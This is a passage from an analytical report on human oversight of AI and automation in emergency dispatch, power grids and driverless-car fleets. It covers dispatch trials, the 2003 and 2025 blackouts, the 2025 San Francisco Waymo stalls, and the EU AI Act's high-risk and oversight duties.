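|---|---|
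| At random | 55.7% |
| Dispatchers without the score | 62.5% |
| Dispatchers with the score | 68.3% |
| Always following the score (estimated) | 72.2% |

The Swedish dispatchers followed the score 80.9% of the time. They had asked for advice when they needed it. One of the waiting patients always had to come first, so the software did not have to detect a rare event and could not raise a false alarm of the kind possible in Copenhagen. This probably explains much of the difference between the trials, although the Swedish dispatchers also had more time.

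Dispatchers followed the software's recommendations almost equally often whether they were marked red, for high confidence, or orange, for low confidence. They followed 81.7% of red recommendations and 80.3% of orange ones, although the red ones would have been correct in 78.5% of cases and the orange ones in only 67.4%. Showing operators how uncertain a recommendation is may therefore not be enough to change how they use it, though doing so seems sensible for grid software.

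The evidence for the main benefit is fragile. The odds ratio was 1.28, with a confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.63, and Spangler and colleagues report that changing the random seed used to fill in missing data could make the result statistically insignificant. They stopped at 1,245 cases instead of the planned 1,500 so that the study could go into a doctoral thesis. Some dispatchers also appear to have repeated the randomisation when the software showed them no advice, which weakens the trial but suggests they wanted the tool.

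### Language models and missed emergencies

These are the only two randomised trials among the 18 studies, published from January 2021 to August 2026, that *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviews. Another 11 built a model and tested it on past data, but none tested it on independent data from elsewhere or checked whether the risks it predicted matched how often the outcomes occurred. *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) presents a model for recognising strokes in Norwegian emergency calls, which has also been tested only on past calls.

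Two of the 18 studies used language models, and neither involved live calls. Shekhar and colleagues found that GPT-4o Mini agreed with paramedics about who should get an ambulance first in 76.5% of written scenarios, and in 93.8% of those where the paramedics were unanimous. GPT-4o Mini dates from 2024 and newer models are far more capable, so these figures probably understate what current models could do. In the other study, Li and colleagues used several AI agents to simulate calls between dispatchers and callers, and physicians judged the advice appropriate in 91% of cases.

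Simulated callers are a poor test of safety, however good the model is. Real callers shout, hang up, speak over each other or say that a gasping patient is breathing. Lee and colleagues report that misleading descriptions and language barriers were common among the cardiac arrests that the Copenhagen software missed after its introduction. A later analysis of the software found that only 17.1% of its alerts were correct, so false alarms were still a problem.

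The review excluded preprints and conference papers and may have missed company reports, so it can't show how many call centres already let AI answer emergency or non-emergency calls. An AI that answers calls would need stronger evidence than one that listens to a dispatcher, because a trained person is still on the line if the Copenhagen software misses a cardiac arrest. A service that uses AI to sort non-emergency calls has to find the few that are about a heart attack and should have gone to the emergency number. If it misses one, it's possible that nobody will notice until the patient gets worse. To measure such misses, the service would have to follow up a random sample of the calls that the AI classified as harmless, because the misses aren't among the calls it escalated.

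Greater accuracy can also come with more missed emergencies. In another study in the review, Wang and colleagues built a model that chose the right level of urgency in 60.8% of cases, compared with 47.6% for call-centre specialists. For every 1,000 patients, it would overestimate urgency for 146 fewer but underestimate it for 14 more. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which the accuracy figure doesn't measure.

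Neither randomised trial was designed to test whether patients did better. In Copenhagen, the heart started beating again in 31.8% of patients with alerts and 28.9% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The lead researcher told Zicari and colleagues that a trial of patient outcomes would have needed several centres or about eight years. The Swedish trial measured who was sickest when help arrived, not whether sending that person the first ambulance improved recovery. Several cities running the same trial could answer both questions much sooner, though they would need comparable software and procedures.

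Workload could limit any of these tools. *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls* (2024) reports that Norwegian dispatchers felt compelled to keep calls short because they had to answer 90% of emergency calls within 10 seconds. Dispatchers at the Oslo centre had spent a median of 55 seconds assessing each stroke patient they failed to identify. Software that learns from the conversation has little speech to analyse in a call that short, and hiring another dispatcher might help more.

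### Evacuations and other rare decisions

City officials face harder versions of these choices in a flood, a large fire or a chemical leak. Software can recommend which district to evacuate or which hospital should get the last generator, but its developers cannot test that advice the way the Copenhagen researchers tested theirs.

The Copenhagen researchers had data on more than a thousand cardiac arrests and a registry that showed who had really had one, whereas a city may order one evacuation in a decade. By the calculation used earlier for test runs without failures, even ten successful recommendations in a row would be consistent with a failure rate of 26%, and no two floods are alike. It is also often impossible to tell afterwards whether the advice was right. If people leave and the water never comes, the evacuation may still have been sensible given the forecast.

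Suppose, with invented numbers, that moving the frail residents of several care homes would cause five deaths, while a flood would kill 40 of them if they stayed. Evacuation then saves lives on average if the chance of a flood is above 5/40, or 12.5%. If one forecast gives 10% and another 20%, the software's recommendation depends on which forecast it uses. Waiting two hours might make the right choice clear, but by then the roads could be under water.

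The early data can be misleading as well as scarce. A program that ranks districts by the number of emergency calls would prioritize places where the phones still work, although they may have failed in the worst-hit district. Its recommendation would look well supported, and an official with ten minutes to decide would have little chance of noticing that calls were missing.

Officials also face choices about values, as traffic engineers do when they weigh drivers against pedestrians. The buses that could evacuate the care homes might instead carry more people, in better health, from an estate where few families own cars. Officials could aim to save the most lives, the most years of life, or the people least able to leave by themselves, and each aim can lead to a different plan. The Swedish researchers faced a small version of this problem when they combined four signs of medical need into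 one score, with weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1. They could check the result against vital signs, but a city has no agreed scale for comparing a care home with an estate.

Singapore's HTX, the public safety agency that worked on the Marina Bay gas model, has signed an agreement with the company Resaro for access to methods of testing AI before deployment, according to GovInsider's *AI for the frontline must be validated, not just deployed*. At the signing, a deputy commissioner of the country's civil defence force argued that officials cannot hand responsibility to an algorithm. Officials can keep that responsibility more easily if they can see which parts of a recommendation are supported by evidence. Engineers can test a flood forecast against past floods and time a bus route in a drill. The city can decide before the emergency whether the care homes or the estate should take priority, and record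 the decision where both the software and the official on duty will use it. Exercises could include a planted flaw, like the test suggested for GridOptions, such as a plan based on call data that omits a whole district.

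## Three power failures and the limits of human intervention

Three power failures show what can prevent people from stepping in. In Ohio in 2003, power lines touched trees, and operators had time to act but didn't know that anything was wrong. In Spain in April 2025, voltage rose out of control, and operators had only seconds to act. In San Francisco that December, a substation caught fire, and a large fleet of driverless cars had to cope with dark traffic lights and needed help from the same remote staff at once. AI caused none of these failures and had a part only in the San Francisco case, through the driverless cars.

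### Ohio, August 2003: an alarm that failed silently

The blackout of 14 August 2003 affected an area with about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). The problems began at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company.

| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:13 | FirstEnergy's reliability operator is already worried about low voltage and asks for support |
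| Afternoon | Three high-voltage lines touch trees and go out of service while the control-room alarm is not working |
| A few minutes after 16:00 | The blackout begins |
| Following days | Some parts of the US wait two days for power, and parts of Ontario have rolling blackouts for over a week |

The operators did not know that the three lines were out, so they "took no action" that might have contained the outage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. The failure was silent because a dead alarm looks the same as a working one with nothing to report. Low voltages throughout the day were another clue, but dispatchers told investigators that the voltages were consistent with past levels, according to the task force's chapter *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*.

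If alarms normally sound often, silence can be a sign that the alarm system has failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a control room gets six alarms an hour on a hot afternoon, and that the chance that the alarm system has failed is one in a thousand. If alarms arrive at random, a working system has a chance of e^(−6), or about 0.25%, of staying silent for an hour. After a silent hour, the chance that the system has failed is therefore about 0.1/(0.1 + 0.25), or 29%. A simple timer could prompt the operators to check. In a control room that gets one alarm a day, a silent hour is almost no evidence of failure, so the only way to find out whether the system is working is to send it a test event and see whether the alarm sounds.

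Any system that people rely on for warnings therefore needs a monitor that runs on a separate computer. For a learned assistant, the monitor must check more than whether the program is running, because the assistant could be giving advice based on measurements that stopped updating an hour ago. Engineers could check the age of the data and regularly test a copy of the program on a stored case with a known overload. If the copy doesn't flag the overload, the operators should get a warning that the assistant is unreliable.

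A second organisation can also act as a monitor, but only if it has good information of its own. The regional grid operator in Indiana also failed to detect the problem.

NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the final report of the North American body responsible for grid reliability, traces the causes to decisions and failures to act by people and organisations, including those responsible for trimming trees. It objects to explanations such as "the alarm processor failed". This correction is useful because a monitor for the alarm would have alerted operators to its failure but would not have got the trees trimmed. Somebody must also be responsible for responding when the monitor reports a fault.

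### Spain and Portugal, April 2025: a few seconds to respond

The blackout of 28 April 2025 was the most severe in Europe in over 20 years. The timeline comes from *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a presentation of the official findings by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. The restoration times come from Meyer-Tien's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*.

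| Time (local time in Spain) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30 | Voltage starts to vary significantly |
| By 12:32 | Operators have damped oscillations on the grid, which also raises voltage, though it stays within limits |
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
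| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 00:22 and 04:00 the next day | Portugal, then Spain, completes restoration |

Only 22 seconds passed between the first of these large losses and the loss of synchronism. The trade site Digital Substation reports that the whole cascade took about 90 seconds, which would still be very little time to diagnose an unfamiliar problem and agree on a response.

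The cascade was so fast because the disconnections reinforced one another. Generators disconnect when voltage gets too high, to protect their equipment. Many generators in Spain had been holding voltage down by absorbing reactive power. When they disconnected, voltage rose further and more generators disconnected.

The expert panel found no single cause. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to run at up to 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. Some generators could disconnect at 435 or 440 kV, which left almost no margin. Some conventional power plants also controlled voltage less than the rules required, and they faced no financial penalty.

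Many wind and solar parks couldn't respond to voltage because they kept reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output. A park that produced 100 MW and absorbed 20 units of reactive power would absorb only 10 units if its output fell to 50 MW, even if voltage was already too high. This is a fault in the control settings and doesn't show that Spain had too much renewable energy. Inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in frequency, was not decisive either. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that even much more inertia would not have kept the grid synchronised.

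Manual control was a separate weakness. Operators in Spain switched shunt reactors by hand. These coils lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. At 12:32, about 58% of the country's reactor capacity was connected, and operators had no time to connect the rest. They had disconnected some of it minutes earlier, when the oscillations pushed voltage too low, according to Power Magazine. They also lacked a live display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying, pv magazine reports.

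If connecting a reactor took three minutes, people would have had to decide by 12:30:16 to connect one before the losses in Badajoz. That was more than two minutes before the loss in Granada. But voltage had been unsettled for two hours by then, so they could have prepared a larger margin if they had known they would need it.

Spain and Portugal had automatic protection that activated as planned, but grid operator Red Eléctrica (2025) acknowledged that its defence system could not isolate an incident of this kind. Part of that system disconnects customers when generation is lost, to bring supply and demand back into balance. This is the right response to a power shortage, but it can raise voltage further when voltage is already too high, because lightly loaded lines push voltage up.

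Power grids therefore need automatic protection that engineers have tested in advance against several kinds of failure. It doesn't have to involve AI. A relay that connects a reactor when voltage passes a set level is about as simple as the conflict monitor in a traffic signal cabinet. But such automatic switching was not widespread in Spain, according to EPRI, the US power industry's research institute.

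Such relays could also do harm, because many of them act on the same grid. Voltage both rose and dipped that day, and relays that disconnected reactors at every dip might have left fewer connected when the final rise came. Engineers could test for this by replaying the recorded morning in a simulator with different relay settings and delays. They should also vary the size and location of the first loss, since relays tuned to one day's events could fail on another. The panel's recommendations include defence plans that can handle fast voltage changes and better voltage control by generators.

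### San Francisco, December 2025: cars waiting for permission

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But sometimes a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for a reply.

Most of the timeline comes from Waymo (2026), a filing to the state regulator, and from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed jointly with the city's police, fire and emergency departments. The time of the first power cuts comes from Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

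| Time (Pacific) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 13:09 | Power cuts begin, though Waymo detected some signal failures as early as noon |
| 14:20 | Firefighters arrive at the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise far above normal |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car, which delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
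| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars |

The cars mostly recognised what they saw. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But 829 cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 23:00, and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they could not proceed without help. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority mistakenly reports these stops as over 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Over 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, but people had to retrieve a car in at least 63 cases.

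Waymo has not published how long the cars stood still, but each stop lasted at least two minutes, so the total must be more than 53 hours. The city identified 42 incidents, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and considers this an undercount because its staff were busy with the emergency. In seven incidents, cars blocked public transport, in one case for 41 minutes.

Emergency workers had a hotline to Waymo, but it became overloaded too. Dispatchers made 31 calls totaling two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo later told city supervisors that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its answers to the hotline. The city therefore had the most trouble getting through to override the cars when it most needed to. There had been a warning six months earlier, when dispatchers made five calls during another emergency without getting an effective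 response.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. I think that is mostly right, but the rule that made a car wait was also a design choice. Stopping is a sensible fallback for one car in a situation its software can't handle, but when dozens of cars stop at junctions during an emergency, they block the streets.

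### Why the queue grew so long

Waymo has not disclosed how many remote staff it has per car, so this calculation is hypothetical. Suppose a fleet has 600 cars and each requests help once an hour on average, for a total of ten requests a minute. If each request takes half a minute to answer, eight workers can handle 16 a minute. When requests are independent, the number in a given minute typically varies by about three (√10), so more than 16 would arrive in only about one minute in forty.

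Now the power fails, and each moving car requests help once every ten minutes. If all 600 cars kept moving, they would make 60 requests a minute. But a waiting car can't make another request, so the queue levels off when the remaining cars make only 16 requests a minute, which happens when 160 are moving and 440 are waiting.

| | Normal evening | Blackout | Blackout, after cars learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|
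| Average driving time between requests | 60 minutes | 10 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Requests per minute if all cars are moving | 10 | 60 | 12 |
| Requests staff can answer per minute | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Cars waiting once the queue settles | about 5 | 440 | about 7 |
| Time until a car gets its answer | about 30 seconds | 27.5 minutes | about 35 seconds |

The number of cars waiting after t minutes is 440(1 − e^(−t/10)), so it passes 170 within five minutes. A manager who took ten minutes to notice the surge would find almost 280 cars waiting. Waymo's later fixes address both the delay and the volume of requests. An alert now warns staff of a sudden rise in requests about dark signals, and the company can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. In the example, cutting requests by four-fifths solves the problem without extra staff, while answering all 60 requests a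 minute would take at least 30 workers.

Efficient staffing makes larger fleets more vulnerable to surges. With ten times as many cars, normal demand would be 100 requests a minute, but if requests were independent, that number would typically vary by only ten. Capacity for 120 requests would cover about the same share of normal minutes as capacity for 16 did for the smaller fleet. Spare capacity would fall from 60% to 20% of normal demand, leaving less for a surge in which every car sends a request at once.

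Staff also need to answer requests in the right order. If one request in twenty came from a car blocking an ambulance or a bus, workers who took those requests first could answer them almost immediately, even with hundreds of other cars waiting. But they need to know which cars those are, and in San Francisco the dispatchers who knew were on hold. Some cars also blocked one another. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, argues that remote assistance may struggle to clear such a jam if it treats each car separately, because some cars have to move before others can.

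A robotaxi company needs enough capacity to handle simultaneous failures. It can provide this by having enough staff, reducing how often cars request help, and giving cars a way to get out of traffic without asking. It also needs to reserve some staff for the emergency hotline, whatever the cars are doing. The city asked the regulator to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and exercises to test them. Koopman, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), wants proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake, which would be a harder test because it could also cut communications between the cars and remote staff.

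Waymo kept its stoppage figures confidential at a hearing on 9 January, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported, but disclosed them three weeks later. In August, the California Public Utilities Commission approved the company's expansion into more of the state. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) reports that staff had asked how Waymo protects riders during major disruptions and were satisfied with the response. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks, but staff ruled that this fell outside their review and left wider policy to a separate proceeding. The approval letter describes procedures and response teams but no exercise in which Waymo had to show that they work. Written procedures are weak evidence that the company can handle a problem that appears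 only when hundreds of cars need help at once.

### Would better AI have noticed sooner?

AI monitoring thousands of measurements might have spotted all three problems before people did. In Ohio, it could have inferred from the flows on other lines that three lines were out of service, even though the alarm had failed, as long as the measurements still reached it. That would have helped, but a working alarm would have been enough. If the AI had replaced the alarm and then failed silently, the operators would have been no better off.

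In Spain, a warning at 12:20 might have given operators time to connect more reactors, and the panel recommends better monitoring of oscillations. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, doubt that AI can be relied on in such events, because cascading failures can go beyond anything its training assumed, and they argue for limits on its autonomy. The Spanish blackout partly supports them, since no European blackout had begun this way before. But their argument is weaker against software that can run physical simulations, which can include collapses that have never happened. I expect such software to become good at warning of voltage problems. Once generators had started to disconnect, though, even a perfect forecast would have helped only equipment that could act on it within seconds.

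In San Francisco, Waymo detected signal failures about five hours before requests surged, and its cars handled dark signals without notable trouble during the first hours, so detection was not the main problem. Better AI could instead have reduced the cars' need for help. Waymo's update is meant to do this, and the queue example suggests it could work very well.

The update also removes some human checks, so it matters how often those checks prevented a mistake. If remote workers told the car to wait in one case out of a thousand, most of the delay was unnecessary, but if they did so in one out of twenty, removing the checks could be dangerous. Waymo could measure this by comparing what each car planned to do with the remote worker's answer in its records.

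### When the backup depends on the same power and suppliers

Waymo had to recall cars at about 15:00 because its own facilities had lost power. This was a small example of a wider problem, which *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study published on 3 December, describes as dependence in both directions. AI is becoming essential to running power grids, but it needs data centres, which need electricity, water and telecommunications.

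AI's dependence on the grid matters most during recovery. Restoring power took nearly 16 hours in Spain, and some parts of the US waited two days in 2003. A utility that plans to use AI for restoration should check that the software, its data and its communications can all run for at least that long without the grid. If they can't, the utility needs a restoration method that works without them.

Pendleton and colleagues are also concerned about the concentration of AI and cloud services in a handful of companies. Suppose a control room has two assistants, and each is unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down together 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. But if both run in the same cloud, and that cloud is down 0.5% of the time, they are down together for at least 44 hours a year. Buying from two vendors gives little protection if both rely on the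 same company, and the utility may not know that they do.

The third concern is that AI will gradually replace workers, leaving fewer chances for people to intervene or reverse course. This could undermine each of the remedies above. A warning that the software has failed is of little use if nobody on duty can run the grid by hand, and a company can't call in extra staff if it no longer employs them. Waymo has the same problem, since somebody has to collect a car that won't move.

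Pendleton and colleagues propose applying established practices for introducing risky technology now, before changing course becomes too expensive. The case for acting early is convincing. San Francisco's agencies say that companies cooperate best while a permit decision is pending, so a city has more influence before a fleet expands. Governments are also encouraging rapid adoption. According to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), the US AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed infrastructure providers to build AI into their daily operations.

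I am less convinced that established practice will be enough. Engineers already knew how to trim trees in 2003, and the solutions recommended after the Spanish blackout were technically available, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*. Companies often lacked a reason to use them. Spanish power plants, for example, faced no financial penalty for poor voltage control. The task force on the 2003 blackout recommended that a single body write and enforce reliability rules, as the Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004) reported. A resilience agenda for AI needs similar enforcement, or companies under pressure to adopt AI quickly will tend to put off the agenda's expensive parts.

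Backup staff and independent suppliers are among those expensive parts, and they look wasteful in any year without an emergency. Utilities could start with something cheaper, such as a restoration drill with the AI switched off and its supplier unreachable. If operators can't finish the drill, the utility learns that it depends on the AI and can train them before a real emergency.

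## Rules on who must be able to stop the system

The EU's AI Act is the main law requiring that people be able to stop an AI system in critical infrastructure. Its requirements for these systems do not apply until December 2027, and they will probably not cover some of the tools in the earlier cases. US security agencies have published advice on the same subject, but companies do not have to follow it.

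### Which systems the Act covers

The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because Annex III lists its purpose. Point 2 of the annex covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Point 5(d) covers AI that classifies emergency calls, dispatches emergency services, sets priorities for dispatch or triages emergency patients, whether or not it is a safety component.

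The definition of a safety component changed in July 2026, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. A component now qualifies in either of two ways:

- its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property
- its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property

The amended Act excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A vendor therefore can't avoid the duties simply by calling its product an optimiser. But most of the hard cases depend on how directly a failure must lead to harm, which the definition doesn't specify.

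The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) interpret the Act narrowly on this point. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a system would have to directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure to qualify. An AI pressure sensor in a water network would qualify, but software that predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance would not, provided separate safety systems keep working. A robot that patrols a heating plant and can only detect faults would not qualify either.

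Some of the European Commission's reasoning is inconsistent. It classes AI that detects heavy objects on vulnerable bridges as high-risk, and compares it to an emergency button because people can manage the bridge without it. But for a platform that analyses traffic flow, it gives the fact that traffic can run without the platform as a reason not to class it as high-risk.

The draft also limits the duties under point 2 to cases where the organisation using the AI is a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive on resilience. The same signal-control software could then be high-risk in one city and unregulated in another. Organisations need not tell vendors whether they are designated, so a buyer's procurement documents may be the only way a vendor learns that its product must comply. Point 2 does not mention designation, and a court could reject this condition.

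None of these interpretations is final. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The Commission published the draft two months before the new definition became law. It has said it will adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

### Applying the definitions to four systems

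The table assumes that each system operates in the EU.

| System | Likely classification | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Signal timings that an engineer approves | not high-risk | whether a bad timing could endanger people despite the review |
| Software that sets signals by itself | high-risk, if the city is a critical entity | whether the conflict monitor already prevents the danger |
| Recommended grid layouts | probably not high-risk | the Commission's examples of similar tools point both ways |
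| Emergency-call alerts | high-risk | whether an exception for minor tasks applies |

Under the draft, whether traffic software is high-risk depends mainly on whether it changes the lights. Software that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights is high-risk, but a platform that provides insights without directly triggering changes is not. The conflict monitor in the signal cabinet prevents conflicting greens whatever the software does, so the vendor of an automatic system could reasonably object to the concern about collisions. But the monitor can't prevent gridlock or blocked ambulances, which are also among the Commission's examples of harm from a failed traffic control system.

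The law firm Cuatrecasas explains that human involvement does not rule out high-risk status under the draft, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose. Yet several of the Commission's grid examples fall outside the high-risk category partly because an operator checks the output.

The grid examples are the hardest to reconcile. Software that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, such as load distribution or grid stability, but not if it detects them for an operator to check. Software that warns the control centre of an impending outage is not high-risk either. The Commission reasons that the warning is only one precaution among several, and that a false warning would not cause an outage.

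But even though the software controls nothing, it would endanger people if it silently stopped giving warnings, as the alarm in Ohio did. A warning system can also start as one precaution among several and become essential as operators stop checking by other means. Regulators who look only at its original purpose would miss that change.

GridOptions, the Dutch tool that recommends substation layouts, only gives operators more options, so it resembles the examples that are not high-risk. However, operators use it to prevent overloads, which could count as a safety purpose. The tool has no learned model, which would not necessarily exempt it but does raise the question of whether it is AI. The amended Act defines what certification bodies may assess using a list of AI technologies that includes systems "based on search and optimisation".

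For emergency calls, the main exception to the high-risk category is Article 6(3). A provider can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk because, for example, it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for a human assessment. The provider must document this argument and register the system. The exception does not cover systems that profile individuals. McCann FitzGerald expect it to matter little for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects infrastructure does more than a minor task.

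Software that only transcribes emergency calls might qualify for the exception. The Copenhagen software is less likely to, because its alerts are meant to change what a dispatcher does during the call. The classification depends on intended purpose rather than results, so its provider would gain little by citing the trial in which alerts made no significant difference.

### What providers and users must do

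A provider, the organisation that develops a high-risk system or has it developed, must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and build in logging. It must also make the system accurate, robust and secure, and design it so that people can oversee it. The current text of that last duty appears on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The people responsible for oversight must be able to:

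- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it so that it comes to a halt "in a safe state"

The provider can build these measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the Act's term for the organisation using the system. They must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The Act requires at least two people to verify a result only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, so a grid controller can act alone.

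Article 26, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider.

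These duties would have prevented some of the weaknesses in the earlier cases. Requiring that overseers have authority and support would make it harder for a city to appoint a token overseer. But Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. Copenhagen's dispatchers could disregard any alert, as the Article requires, and they still missed 22 cardiac arrests even though a correct alert was on the screen. The duty about automation bias requires only that people can remain aware of it, and a tired overseer who is aware of it can still follow a bad recommendation.

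Technical standards could fill this gap by requiring providers to test oversight with planted errors and report how many operators caught. But European standards bodies are behind schedule, which is one reason lawmakers gave for postponing the duties.

### Weaker rights for people affected by infrastructure

Article 27 of the Act requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. Infrastructure systems under point 2 are exempt. The 2026 amendments changed only the paragraphs about data-protection assessments and the questionnaire template, so the exemption remains. An emergency service that uses call-classification software must do the assessment, because that software comes under point 5(d).

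The Act has the same gap elsewhere. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with high-risk AI, but it excludes point 2 systems. These systems are also listed in national registers instead of the EU-wide database. Residents can complain to the authority that enforces the Act, but the Act gives them no power to pause a system.

These exemptions have some justification. A list of every AI system in the power grid would help an attacker, and a signal timing is rarely a decision about one identifiable person. But traffic lights and power cuts can treat whole groups unfairly. A rights assessment is meant to examine cases such as an optimiser that makes pedestrians wait longer near a home for older people.

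### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Union has replaced that date with the following ones:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | duties for Annex III systems, including infrastructure and emergency calls |
| 2 August 2028 | duties for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

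A system already in service on the relevant date is otherwise exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of an old model. If a vendor sells its first unit in November 2027, a private utility could buy an identical one years later without the high-risk duties applying to the vendor or the utility. This gives vendors a reason to keep old designs unchanged, even when a redesign would make them safer.

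Copenhagen's emergency medical service is a public body that has used its software since 2020, so it would have until August 2030 to comply, unless a significant redesign after December 2027 makes the duties apply sooner. It is unclear whether a state-owned grid company would count as a public authority.

Providers and deployers of any AI system must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Since July 2026, the Act has made clear that they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge, so the one-hour session that Copenhagen's dispatchers received might well be enough to meet this duty.

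### Advice from the security agencies

On 3 December 2025, agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes. NSA (2025), the US National Security Agency, announced it together with CISA and the other agencies. CDO Magazine's *CISA Unveils 4 Principles for the Secure Integration of AI* (2025) summarises its principles, which are in essence:

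1. understand the risks of AI and train staff to deal with them
2. consider whether a particular use is justified, including its effects on data security and dependence on vendors
3. set up governance and keep testing the models
4. build oversight and safety practices into the AI and the equipment it affects

The agencies advise that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in these settings. They also want AI systems to be able to fail without disrupting critical operations, and they want operators to include AI failures in their existing safety and incident-response procedures. The risks they name include "safety-process bypasses", where a new AI tool provides a way around an established check.

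Language models have improved greatly in the year since then, but the advice still makes sense. A model that solves hard mathematical problems can still receive an out-of-date map of the grid, and its general ability doesn't show that a particular control room has connected it correctly. It is harder to define what counts as a safety decision. If the language model in RTE's study assistant leaves an overload out of its summary and the operator relies on that summary, the omission has the same effect as a decision that the overload doesn't matter.

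Later US guidance is also voluntary, including Sheh and Stanley's 2026 concept note for NIST, which is an early step towards fuller guidance. But American grid companies must follow reliability standards on subjects such as emergency operations and automatic load shedding, whether or not they use AI. A utility can ignore the agencies' advice on language models without breaking any rule, although a regulator or court might hold that against it after an accident.

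### When an override makes a system safer

Article 14 and the agencies' guidance are both based on the assumption that a system is safer if a person can override it. This holds only if the person has information that something is wrong, enough time to act and the authority to do so, and if there is a safe state the system can return to. Operators in Ohio lacked the information, and those in Spain lacked the time. San Francisco's dispatchers could not reach the company that controlled the stalled cars, and stopping, which was the cars' fallback, was itself a hazard.

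Letting people override the software also has a drawback, because they sometimes reject good decisions. In an invented example, the software makes 1,000 decisions, 10 of them wrong. An operator overrides 7 of the 10 wrong decisions, but also about 20 (2%) of the 990 good ones.

| | No override | Override | Override with a mild fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions that go ahead | 10 | 3 | 3 |
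| Good decisions overridden | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Harm from each mistaken override, compared with a wrong decision | – | the same | one-tenth |
| Total harm | 10 | 23 | 5 |

Although the operator is quite good at spotting errors, the override more than doubles the harm if mistaken overrides are as harmful as wrong decisions. With a mild fallback, such as a fixed timing plan that delays drivers by a few seconds, the override halves the harm. A city should therefore improve the fallback before it tries to make its operators more vigilant. This matters more as the software improves, because operators have fewer errors to catch and more good decisions to reject by mistake.

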